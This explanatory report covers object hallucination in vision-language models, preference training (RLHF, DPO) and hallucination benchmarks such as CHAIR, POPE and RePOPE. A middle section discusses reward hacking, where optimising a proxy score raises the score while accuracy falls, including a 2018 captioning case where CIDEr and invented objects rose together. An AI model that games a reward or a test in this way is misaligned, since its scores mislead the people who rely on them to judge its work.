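# Object hallucination in vision-language models as a failure of proxy reward training

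## What are object hallucination and preference training?

A vision-language model, such as a chatbot that answers questions about photographs, takes an image and some text as input and writes text as output. Research papers also call these models LVLMs, MLLMs or LMMs. Object hallucination occurs when the model's text says an object is in the image but it isn't. Preference training is a late stage of training that uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, to make the model more likely to give the better kind of answer. Since 2023 researchers have tried using it to reduce object hallucination, reasoning that people will prefer true descriptions to false ones, so training on their choices will make the model's descriptions more accurate.

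### What counts as an object hallucination

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. One captioning system wrote that she was sitting on a bench, but the photograph contains no bench. The rest of the caption is correct, the sentence reads well, and someone making a call could plausibly be sitting on a bench. Leaving out an object is different, because nobody expects a caption to list everything in the scene.

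Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, use the term only for errors about whether an object exists, not for errors of number, attribute or position. If the caption had wrongly counted two women, that would be an error of number. Calling a black phone red would be an error of attribute, and placing the phone in her lap when it is at her ear would be an error of position.

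The distinction matters when reading reported figures because many studies count all of these errors together. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the false passages in model answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5% and attributes for 10.0%. In the same study, human annotators found some hallucination in 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, but a hallucinated object in only 22.6%.

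Some evidence suggests that the kinds of hallucination also differ inside the model. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) identifies internal components that push five open models towards false claims that an object is present. Damping those components also reduced errors about relations between objects, but not errors about attributes. When asked about absent objects that often accompany the ones in the picture, the five models wrongly answered yes between 12.6% and 15.9% of the time. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, so these rates cannot be assumed to apply to the largest commercial systems.

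### How a vision-language model works

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a useful example because its parts are simple and several later experiments on preference training start from it. LLaVA has three parts. An image encoder (CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions) turns the image into a grid of numerical vectors. A projection, which in LLaVA is a single matrix, converts each vector to the size the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the user's question and writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Some models connect the parts differently, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, which brings the image in through dedicated attention layers inside the language model.

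The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid v, q, y_{<i})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Each token depends on both the image and the text so far, but the formula does not fix how much weight the image gets, so a model can produce a probable next word from the preceding words alone.

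The encoder and the language model first learn separately, the encoder from images and the language model from text. An alignment step then connects them. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues trained only the projection matrix in this step, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. Next comes instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each token in them. LLaVA's chatbot version used 158,000 examples for this step, which updated the projection matrix and the language model. The encoder stayed frozen in both steps, so any detail it misses never reaches the language model.

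### From example answers to preferences

Supervised fine-tuning contains only answers to copy. It includes no examples of what to avoid, and Yu and colleagues argue that this is why instruction-tuned models hallucinate: without negative feedback they do not learn where the boundary of acceptable behaviour lies. Preference training supplies the missing half. Its basic unit is the preference pair, two answers to the same image and prompt with one preferred and one rejected. For the photograph above, the pair might be:

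- preferred, $y_w$: "A woman is talking on a cell phone."
- rejected, $y_l$: "A woman is talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench."

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps after SFT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its standard form for text. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) extends it to vision-language models by adding the image to the input, so $x$ below stands for the image and the prompt together.

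In the first step developers fit a reward model, $r_\phi(x, y)$, which gives any answer $y$ a single score. It usually begins as a copy of the SFT model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other depends only on the difference between the two scores.

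Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model scores the true caption 1.2 and the caption with the bench 0.4. The implied probability that a person prefers the true caption is $\sigma(1.2 - 0.4) = 0.69$, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would raise the true caption's score relative to the other. The label records only which caption the person preferred, not why. From this one pair, the reward model could learn to penalize mentions of absent benches, or just as easily to favor short captions.

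In the second step the language model learns to write answers that score well:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, is called the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the prompts in the data and the answers that the policy writes to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy differs from the reference model by averaging $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the policy generates. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. If the policy has raised the log-probability of the true caption from −12 to −10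 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty on that caption is 0.2 and its reward falls from 1.2 to 1.0.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to such answers and also stops it collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty more loosely as a way to stay close to a style one wants to keep. For object hallucination, the penalty also has a drawback, because it ties the policy to an SFT model that already invents objects.

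Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same $x$, so $Z(x)$, which is hard to compute, cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which the policy's log-probability for answer $y$ exceeds the reference model's. The loss, averaged over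 the preference pairs, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

For the same pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy starts equal to the reference, so $h_\theta$ is 0 for both captions and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the true caption from −12 to −10 and lowers that of the caption with the bench from −15 to −18, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.47. DPO gives most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, but it gets no more information about why a caption was preferred than the reward model did.

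### Proxy reward and reward hacking

Nobody can write down a formula for a good description of a photograph, so training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want. In RLHF the proxy is the fitted reward model. With AI feedback it is based on another model's judgements, and with verifiable rewards on checking a final answer against a known correct one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as $r^*(x, y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde{r}(x, y)$, and call the difference between them the proxy gap. Early in training, the true objective and the proxy tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards outputs that were rare when the proxy was fitted, and for these the score can rise while the quality falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops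 being a good measure once it becomes a target.

This result is called reward hacking, though definitions differ in strictness. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the example of an owner who wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0), but the owner values it less (1 against 2). Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant. The proof shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not that training would find that change.

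Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way closer to practice. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which in RLHF is the SFT model. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. They also prove that maximising the proxy minus a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. This gives the usual KL penalty some theoretical support, although they argue for a different measure of distance.

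By that definition, a vision-language model would not count as hacked if preference training made it more fluent but left it describing just as many objects that aren't in the image. Sun and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean high reward model scores that don't necessarily bring better human judgements. Their sense suits object hallucination better, because training meant to improve accuracy has failed if the score rises and accuracy doesn't.

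### Why models hallucinate before any reward

The causes of object hallucination lie in the stages before preference training. Captioning systems described objects that weren't in the image well before anyone trained vision-language models on preferences.

One cause of object hallucination is that some words tend to go together whatever the image shows. Rohrbach and colleagues tested for this by training two models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioning system had described a plate of food with broccoli "and a fork", though there was no fork in the image. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, whereas the language-only model ranked "fork" first. Across the systems they compared, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language-only model's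 predictions.

Those were small networks from 2018, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in four vision-language models from 2023. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Of the objects the models mentioned that weren't in the picture, 42% to 55% were among the ten most common in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. If errors were spread evenly over the 80 kinds, any ten would account for 12.5%. Part of the excess may only reflect that models mention common objects more often, whether or not they are in the picture.

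Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) go further in *NoLan*, arguing that language habits are the main cause and that the image encoder contributes little. They took questions of the form "is there an elephant in the image?" that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong and tested its encoder alone, by comparing the encoder's vector for the image with its vector for a short phrase naming the object. The encoder was right 83% of the time, but its other scores weaken the inference. A precision of 83.7%, a recall of 98.3% and an accuracy of 83.0% are consistent only if the object was present in about 82% of these cases. Most of LLaVA-1.5's errors were therefore denials of objects that were there, and answering yes every time would have been right about 82% of the time. In the remaining cases, where LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated an absent object, the same scores imply that the encoder was wrong about 85% of the time.

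Their other evidence is better. They compared LLaVA-1.5's output with its language model's output from the question alone, and the two were much closer on wrong answers (a KL divergence of 0.46) than on right ones (1.20). A faint visual signal would produce the same pattern, so this does not distinguish the causes either. But when they subtracted the text-only scores from the normal ones as the model generated its answers, accuracy rose by up to 6.45 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which is hard to explain unless language habits were causing some of the errors.

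Weak perception is the other long-suspected cause. *Watch Closely* (2025) attributes object hallucination to both causes, and notes that the visual part of a model may omit or misdescribe objects that take up little of the image. It adds that the share of image information declines as the answer gets longer, and that a false object from poor perception can lead the language model to add more. The circuit study by Liu and colleagues also makes it look unlikely that the two causes can be cleanly separated. In all five models, the components that supported the right answer on correct cases tended to support the false one on hallucinated cases. The published experiments do not show how much each cause contributes, and I would not put a number on it.

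Instruction data are another source of hallucination. To make LLaVA's 158,000 examples, Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions of each COCO image and a list of its labelled objects with bounding-box coordinates. GPT-4 then wrote conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions as if it could see the image. Wherever a fluent description needed more than the captions and boxes provided, GPT-4 could only fill in what such scenes usually contain, and LLaVA learned to imitate the result. Later datasets addressed this problem. *To See is to Believe* (2023), for example, describes instruction data from GPT-4V, which had access to the images.

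Yu and colleagues point to two more mismatches between text and image. Captions collected from the web often describe things that are not in the picture, and random cropping, a routine way of varying training images, can cut out an object that the text still mentions. Yu and colleagues report fewer hallucinations after leaving out cropping and after further training on human-labelled questions and answers. Removing bad examples may not be enough, though. When Sun and colleagues used a reward model to filter out 30% to 70% of LLaVA's instruction data, results on two hallucination tests hardly changed. They suggest that the model still received no negative feedback, or that their reward model was a poor filter.

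Even accurate example answers can teach a model to guess. Sun and colleagues, following an argument by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, observe that the person writing an example answer does not know what the model can make out in the image. Suppose a labeller mentions a small dog in the background, but the image encoder captures only a blur. Training on that answer still raises the probability of "dog". After many such cases, the model learns to name a plausible object when the visual evidence is missing.

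One of their examples shows the habit. The question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the image has no rider. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better instruction data answered that it was a man. After preference training, the model wrote that the image showed only a parked motorcycle and did not provide enough information to tell. This answer was more careful, but it went on to discuss what the rider's gender might be.

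Preference training can reduce object hallucination, leave it unchanged, or increase it, depending on the reward. Under the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the SFT model's odds of the true caption over the caption with the bench by $\exp\big((r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))/\beta\big)$. If the reward is higher for the true caption, the invented bench becomes rarer. If the two rewards are equal, the odds don't change. If the reward is higher for the caption with the bench, the invented bench becomes more common.

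## How is object hallucination measured?

To tell whether a reward has made object hallucination rarer or more common, researchers check descriptions against a list of what the image contains, ask the model yes-or-no questions about single objects, or have a person or another model judge whole answers. A model can do well by one method and badly by another, so a claim that hallucination fell by some percentage means little without the name of the test.

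### Counting false objects in descriptions

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018 because the usual caption scores, which measure similarity to captions written by people, could favour a false caption. One of those scores, CIDEr, gave 0.87 to the caption with the bench and only 0.54 to another system's caption that mentioned just the woman and her phone. CHAIR has two forms:

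$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{false object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIRi is the fraction of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIRs is the fraction of captions that mention at least one absent object. Suppose a model captions an image "A man sits at a dining table with a laptop, a cup and a cell phone", but the image contains no cup or phone. Two of the five objects named are absent, so CHAIRi is 2/5, or 40%. If a second caption names three objects and all are present, CHAIRi over the two captions is 2/8, or 25%, and CHAIRs is 1/2, or 50%.

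To count the objects, a program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to match words to the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, so that "player" counts as a person and "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears either in COCO's labels or in the captions that people wrote for the image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources made the rates too high. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, though people call either one a table, and people rarely mention everything in a scene.

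The list of 80 objects is also CHAIR's main limitation. Lamps are not on it, so a model can invent them without affecting its score. Errors of colour, number or position don't count either. The score also depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and CHAIRs from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words. MultiModal-GPT, another model from 2023, had a higher CHAIRi than LLaVA with the first prompt and a slightly lower one with the second.

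Object HalBench, in the version that Yu and colleagues used for RLHF-V, applies the same kind of count to detailed descriptions of COCO images. It uses eight differently worded prompts so that the result depends less on any one wording. In their tests, 63.0% of the original LLaVA's descriptions contained a false object, as did 13.6% of GPT-4V's. Of all the object mentions in the descriptions, 29.5% were false for LLaVA and 7.3% for GPT-4V. The count still doesn't cover objects that COCO leaves unlabelled.

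Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a test on new annotations. They collected 1,004 images from the test sets of public datasets and from copyright-free collections, because models had already trained on the usual annotated images and scored too well on them. Annotators listed all the visible objects, including background ones such as carpet and floor. They also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to imagine. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." Let $M$ be the objects it mentions, $A$ the objects annotated as present and $H$ the absent objects it might imagine. For each answer,

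$$\mathrm{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|M \cap A|}{|M|} \qquad \mathrm{Cover} = \frac{|M \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \mathrm{Cog} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

A fourth score, Hal, is 1 if the answer contains any false object and 0 otherwise. If the annotators had listed ten objects in the picture of the man at the table, and had marked the cup as an object models are likely to invent, the caption above would have a CHAIR of 40%, a Cover of 30%, a Cog of 20% and a Hal of 1. Figures reported as CHAIR are not always the same quantity, because AMBER averages each score over answers instead of pooling all mentions. The two captions that had a CHAIRi of 25% would have a CHAIR of 20% on AMBER.

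Cover, which this report calls coverage, is the share of annotated objects a model names, so it shows how much the model said to get its hallucination rate. GPT-4V named 67.1% of the annotated objects and Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba, named 49.4%. A smaller share of GPT-4V's mentions was false (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its answers contained a false object (30.7% against 23.6%) because longer lists give more chances for a mistake. The combined AMBER Score leaves Cover out, so a model can improve its score by naming fewer objects. AMBER also discards nouns that appear nowhere in its annotations, so it still misses sufficiently unusual hallucinated objects.

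### Asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative to CHAIR. It replaces the description with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard test has 500 COCO images and six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that aren't. It comes in three versions, which differ only in the absent objects:

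- random: any objects missing from the image
- popular: the missing objects that are most common in the whole dataset
- adversarial: the missing objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image

For an image of a plate of broccoli with no cutlery, the random version might include a question about a surfboard, the popular version one about a person, and the adversarial version one about a fork.

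The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects to which it says yes):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On the adversarial version, the original LLaVA answered yes to 99.1% of the questions. Its recall was 99.9%, its precision 50.4% and its F1 67.0. A program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 66.7. A model that never affirmed an absent object but denied half of the present ones would have the same F1, with 100% precision and 50% recall. F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the share of yes answers, which Li and colleagues also report.

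The evidence that POPE is steadier than CHAIR is weaker than it looks. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that, across four wordings of each test on LLaVA, the standard deviation was 0.78 for POPE's F1 score and 3.22 for CHAIRi. But the four F1 scores ran from 66.67 to 68.65, close to what a model would get by always answering yes. LLaVA was answering yes to almost every question, so changing the wording could alter its score only slightly.

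Li and colleagues also checked whether models' yes-or-no answers agree with their image descriptions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects and mentioned only 5 of them in its captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 and mentioned none, but its captions in the CHAIR test were only about eight words long, which left little room for contradictions. Sun and colleagues found that yes-or-no results sometimes disagree with a model's detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues left yes-or-no tests out of their RLHF-V evaluation because they judged them a poor guide to long answers.

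Training on the question format can also raise a model's POPE score. When Sun and colleagues added multiple-choice questions to LLaVA's instruction data, its POPE score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, but its score on their own test of free-form answers fell from 1.3 to 1.1. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes models on about 160,000 yes-or-no questions about COCO objects, then tests them on POPE. A higher score after such training may be weak evidence that a model hallucinates fewer objects when it describes images.

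POPE's format is easy to run and adapt, which helps explain why it is still used. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) runs POPE on COCO and two other image collections, with 27,000 questions in all, and *H-POPE* (2024) extends the polling to attributes. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and adds a set built from Pascal VOC, with three absent objects for every present one. That ratio changes what the scores mean, because always answering yes would give an F1 of 40 on this set, compared with 66.7 on POPE.

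AMBER also has a yes-or-no part, which covers existence, attributes and contact between objects. Wang and colleagues calculate precision and recall on the questions whose right answer is no, whereas POPE uses those whose right answer is yes, so a model gets no credit for saying yes to everything. The original LLaVA scored an F1 of 8.4 on existence. But the existence questions all concern absent objects, so a model that always said no would get them all right. Its bias would show only in the other questions and in the accuracy over the whole set.

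### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE takes all its answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) reports a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV, and offers a corrected version, POPE-R. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) measured these errors. Two people rechecked all 500 images and agreed on a label of yes, no or ambiguous for every question.

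In POPE, 9.3% of the questions labelled "yes" were labelled wrongly and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The errors included a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. Among the questions labelled "no", 1.7% were labelled wrongly and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because the original annotators had missed something small, such as a person behind glass. RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions, such as those that depend on whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

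These rates limit how high a truthful model can score on the original labels. If a model answered every clear question truthfully and happened to match POPE's label on every ambiguous one, its recall would be only 90.7%, and its F1 on the random version would be about 95.0. InternVL2.5-26B, an open model with 26 billion parameters, scored 94.7. Its recall was 93.5%, which it could reach only by saying yes to some objects that the new labels mark as absent, so POPE was giving credit for hallucinations at the top of the scale.

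Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 open models against both sets of labels. The scores below are averages over the three versions of the test. The last column shows how often the model said an object was present when the corrected labels marked it absent.

| Model | F1, original labels (rank) | F1, corrected labels (rank) | False yes rate, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) | 13.9% |
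| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 (2nd) | 94.1 (3rd) | 5.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) | 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8 (11th) | 88.2 (17th) | 20.6% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) | 3.9% |

With the original labels, the top three models are within 0.2 points of one another, but the first answers yes about absent objects more than twice as often as either of the other two. InternVL2.5-78B makes the fewest such errors of the five but ranks twelfth. The MPO model, a version of InternVL2.5-26B with further preference training, makes this error more often than the version without that training. Anyone using POPE to judge whether preference training has reduced hallucination should look at the false yes rate before F1.

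Correcting the labels doesn't make the test much harder. Many of the 17 models still get more than 90% right on both present and absent objects, and Neuhaus and Hein think the absent objects in the random version are too easy to distinguish models reliably. In that version, the number of false yes answers roughly doubled for most models after relabelling, so bad labels had hidden about half of these errors. Neuhaus and Hein recommend also using another test, such as DASH-B, which has the same format but harder absent objects.

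### Covering up an object

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, made the questions harder by editing the images. Their test, POPEv2, pairs 500 images from COCO's training set, which many vision-language models have learned from, with copies in which a black patch hides one object. The model must say whether that object is in each image, and the correct answer is yes for the original and no for the copy.

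LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the right answer for only 49.0% of the edited copies, and InternVL2-26B for 65.2%. Among the three Qwen2-VL models, accuracy fell as size increased, from 94.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 77.8% for the 7-billion one and 64.2% for the 72-billion one. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely on associations learned in training instead of the image. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states correctly identified whether the object was visible about 95% of the time, while the models' own answers were right about 81% of the time. This suggests that the information had reached the language model in some cases where its answer was wrong.

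However, a black patch hides an object without removing the clues around it. If a desk has a keyboard, a mouse and a black rectangle where the screen should be, "yes, there is a monitor" is a sensible guess. Larger models may be better at such guesses, which would explain why larger versions of Qwen2-VL scored worse. The low scores do show that these models assert things they cannot see, but they are a less reliable estimate of how often the models would invent an object in an ordinary photograph.

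### Judging whole answers

People mostly ask vision-language models open questions, and a list of objects isn't enough to grade the replies. Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination in these replies. It has 96 questions, each with its own image, in eight categories such as counting, spatial relations and objects that aren't in the image. They chose questions that made a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, so the test is deliberately hard and its hallucination rates don't describe everyday use.

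GPT-4 scores the answers from 0 to 6. Sun and colleagues used a text-only version, so instead of the image it received the names of the objects in the image and a reference answer written by a person. They report that, for answers from two models, its judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's in 94% of cases.

The MMHal-Bench score combines accuracy with informativeness, so it is hard to read as a measure of hallucination. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports three models that each hallucinated in 32.3% of their answers but scored 2.95, 3.15 and 3.19. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated slightly more often, in 34.4% of its answers, but scored higher, at 3.31. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and advise using MMHal-Bench together with a test of general helpfulness.

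The judge is a further problem. In their RLHF-V study, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, because the text it received left out too much of the image. If an answer mentions a clock that neither the object list nor the model answer includes, GPT-4 cannot know whether the clock is there. They kept GPT-4's marks for informativeness only and had people decide which answers contained hallucinations. Four of the models they tested also appear in *RLAIF-V*, where GPT-4 did the marking:

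| Model | Answers with a hallucination, by people | By GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 65.6% | 62.5% |
| RLHF-V | 52.1% | 51.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4V | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The two studies may not have marked identical answers, so some of the difference could come from the models. Still, three of the four rates nearly match, and the fourth differs by 13 questions. People found RLHF-V and Qwen-VL-Chat equally prone to hallucinate, whereas GPT-4 rated Qwen-VL-Chat much better. Later papers have complicated comparisons further by changing the judge. For example, *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. Scores from different judges should not go into the same comparison.

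Yu and colleagues' own test, MHumanEval, uses human annotators instead of an automatic judge. Its 146 samples combine the 96 questions from MMHal-Bench with 50 prompts from Object HalBench. The annotators mark each false passage and record whether it concerns an object, a position, a number or something else. This is the only test here that detects invented objects and wrong counts equally well, and it keeps object errors separate from the rest. But every new model needs new annotation, and in *RLAIF-V* the annotators recorded only whether an answer contained any hallucination, to save money. The sample is also small. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way on 146 answers and 10 points on the 96 of MMHal-Bench, so many of the differences that papers report between similar models could be noise.

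Yu, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the automatic judge more reliable by giving it longer descriptions of the images. Their benchmark, RefoMB, has 120 images, each with three instructions and a description; the descriptions average 706 words. GPT-4V and GPT-4 drafted the descriptions, then people corrected and extended them over at least three rounds. A text-only GPT-4 uses the description to compare the tested model's answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction, and decides which has fewer hallucinations and which is more helpful overall. Yu, Zhang and colleagues chose a text-only judge because GPT-4V, which can see the image, often made mistakes about which objects were present and how many there were.

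People agreed with 96 of 100 of these verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 when MMHal-Bench scores were used to choose the better of two answers. The 94% agreement that Sun and colleagues found was for an easier task, spotting whether a single answer contains an error. RefoMB's two verdicts can also differ widely. On the 99 instructions used for development, the 12-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model had a win rate against GPT-4V of 58.1% for trustworthiness but only 28.3% overall, so reporting the trustworthiness figure alone would be misleading about how good the answers were.

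### How much room the tests leave

*RLAIF-V* reports results from most of these tests in one table. The table includes POVID, a 2024 method that uses rules to make preference pairs from distorted images or altered answers. Lower is better in the two hallucination-rate columns, and higher is better in the rest.

| Model | Object HalBench, response level | MHumanEval, response level | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER yes-or-no F1 |
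|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.5% | 67.1% | 1.86 | 77.7 |
| POVID 7B | 48.1% | 67.8% | 2.08 | 87.4 |
| RLHF-V 13B | 12.2% | 55.5% | 2.45 | 75.0 |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 4.5% | 35.6% | 3.15 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 3.49 | 87.4 |

POVID matches GPT-4V on AMBER's questions but mentions an object that isn't in the image in nearly half of its descriptions. RLHF-V puts few false objects in its descriptions but has a lower F1 than LLaVA-1.5 on the questions. Both results are valid because answering a direct question about an object is a different skill from describing an image without adding absent objects, and a method can train one without the other.

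Yu, Zhang and colleagues describe the hallucination of common objects as "mostly eliminated". That is a fair description of their best model, which had a hallucination rate of 4.5% on Object HalBench, but not of most of the others they tested. Even for their best model, people found some kind of hallucination in 35.6% of answers on MHumanEval. Some of these were errors of number or position, and others may have involved objects outside the 80 COCO categories that Object HalBench checks.

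For newer models, the published scores in these sources come mostly from POPE and its relatives. InternVL2.5-26B scored 94.7 out of a possible 95.0 on the random version, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The adversarial version leaves more. With the original labels, a truthful model could reach about 94 on it, but the best of the 17 models in *RePOPE*, Ovis2-8B from early 2025, scored 88.3. The five models in the 2026 circuit study also still made errors of this kind. All of these models are open and most are small, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading commercial systems of 2026.

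## Why would a reward pay for objects that are not in the image?

The earliest clear case is from 2018, five years before researchers applied RLHF to models like LLaVA. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning systems before and after reinforcement learning to maximise CIDEr, the score that was higher for the caption with the invented bench. For one system, TopDown, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

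### A caption score as the reward

To compare a caption with the ones that people wrote for the same image, CIDEr splits each caption into runs of one to four words. A run gets more weight if it is frequent in that caption and rare in the captions of other images, so "surfboard" counts for more than "on a". The weights for runs of $n$ words form a vector $g_n$, and the score for a caption $c$ is its average cosine similarity to the $m$ human captions $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

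$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\|g_n(c)\|\;\|g_n(s_j)\|}$$

Published scores are this value multiplied by a constant, so they can exceed 100. The formula does not use the image. A false object lowers the score in the same way as any other unmatched word of the same weight, even a harmless one.

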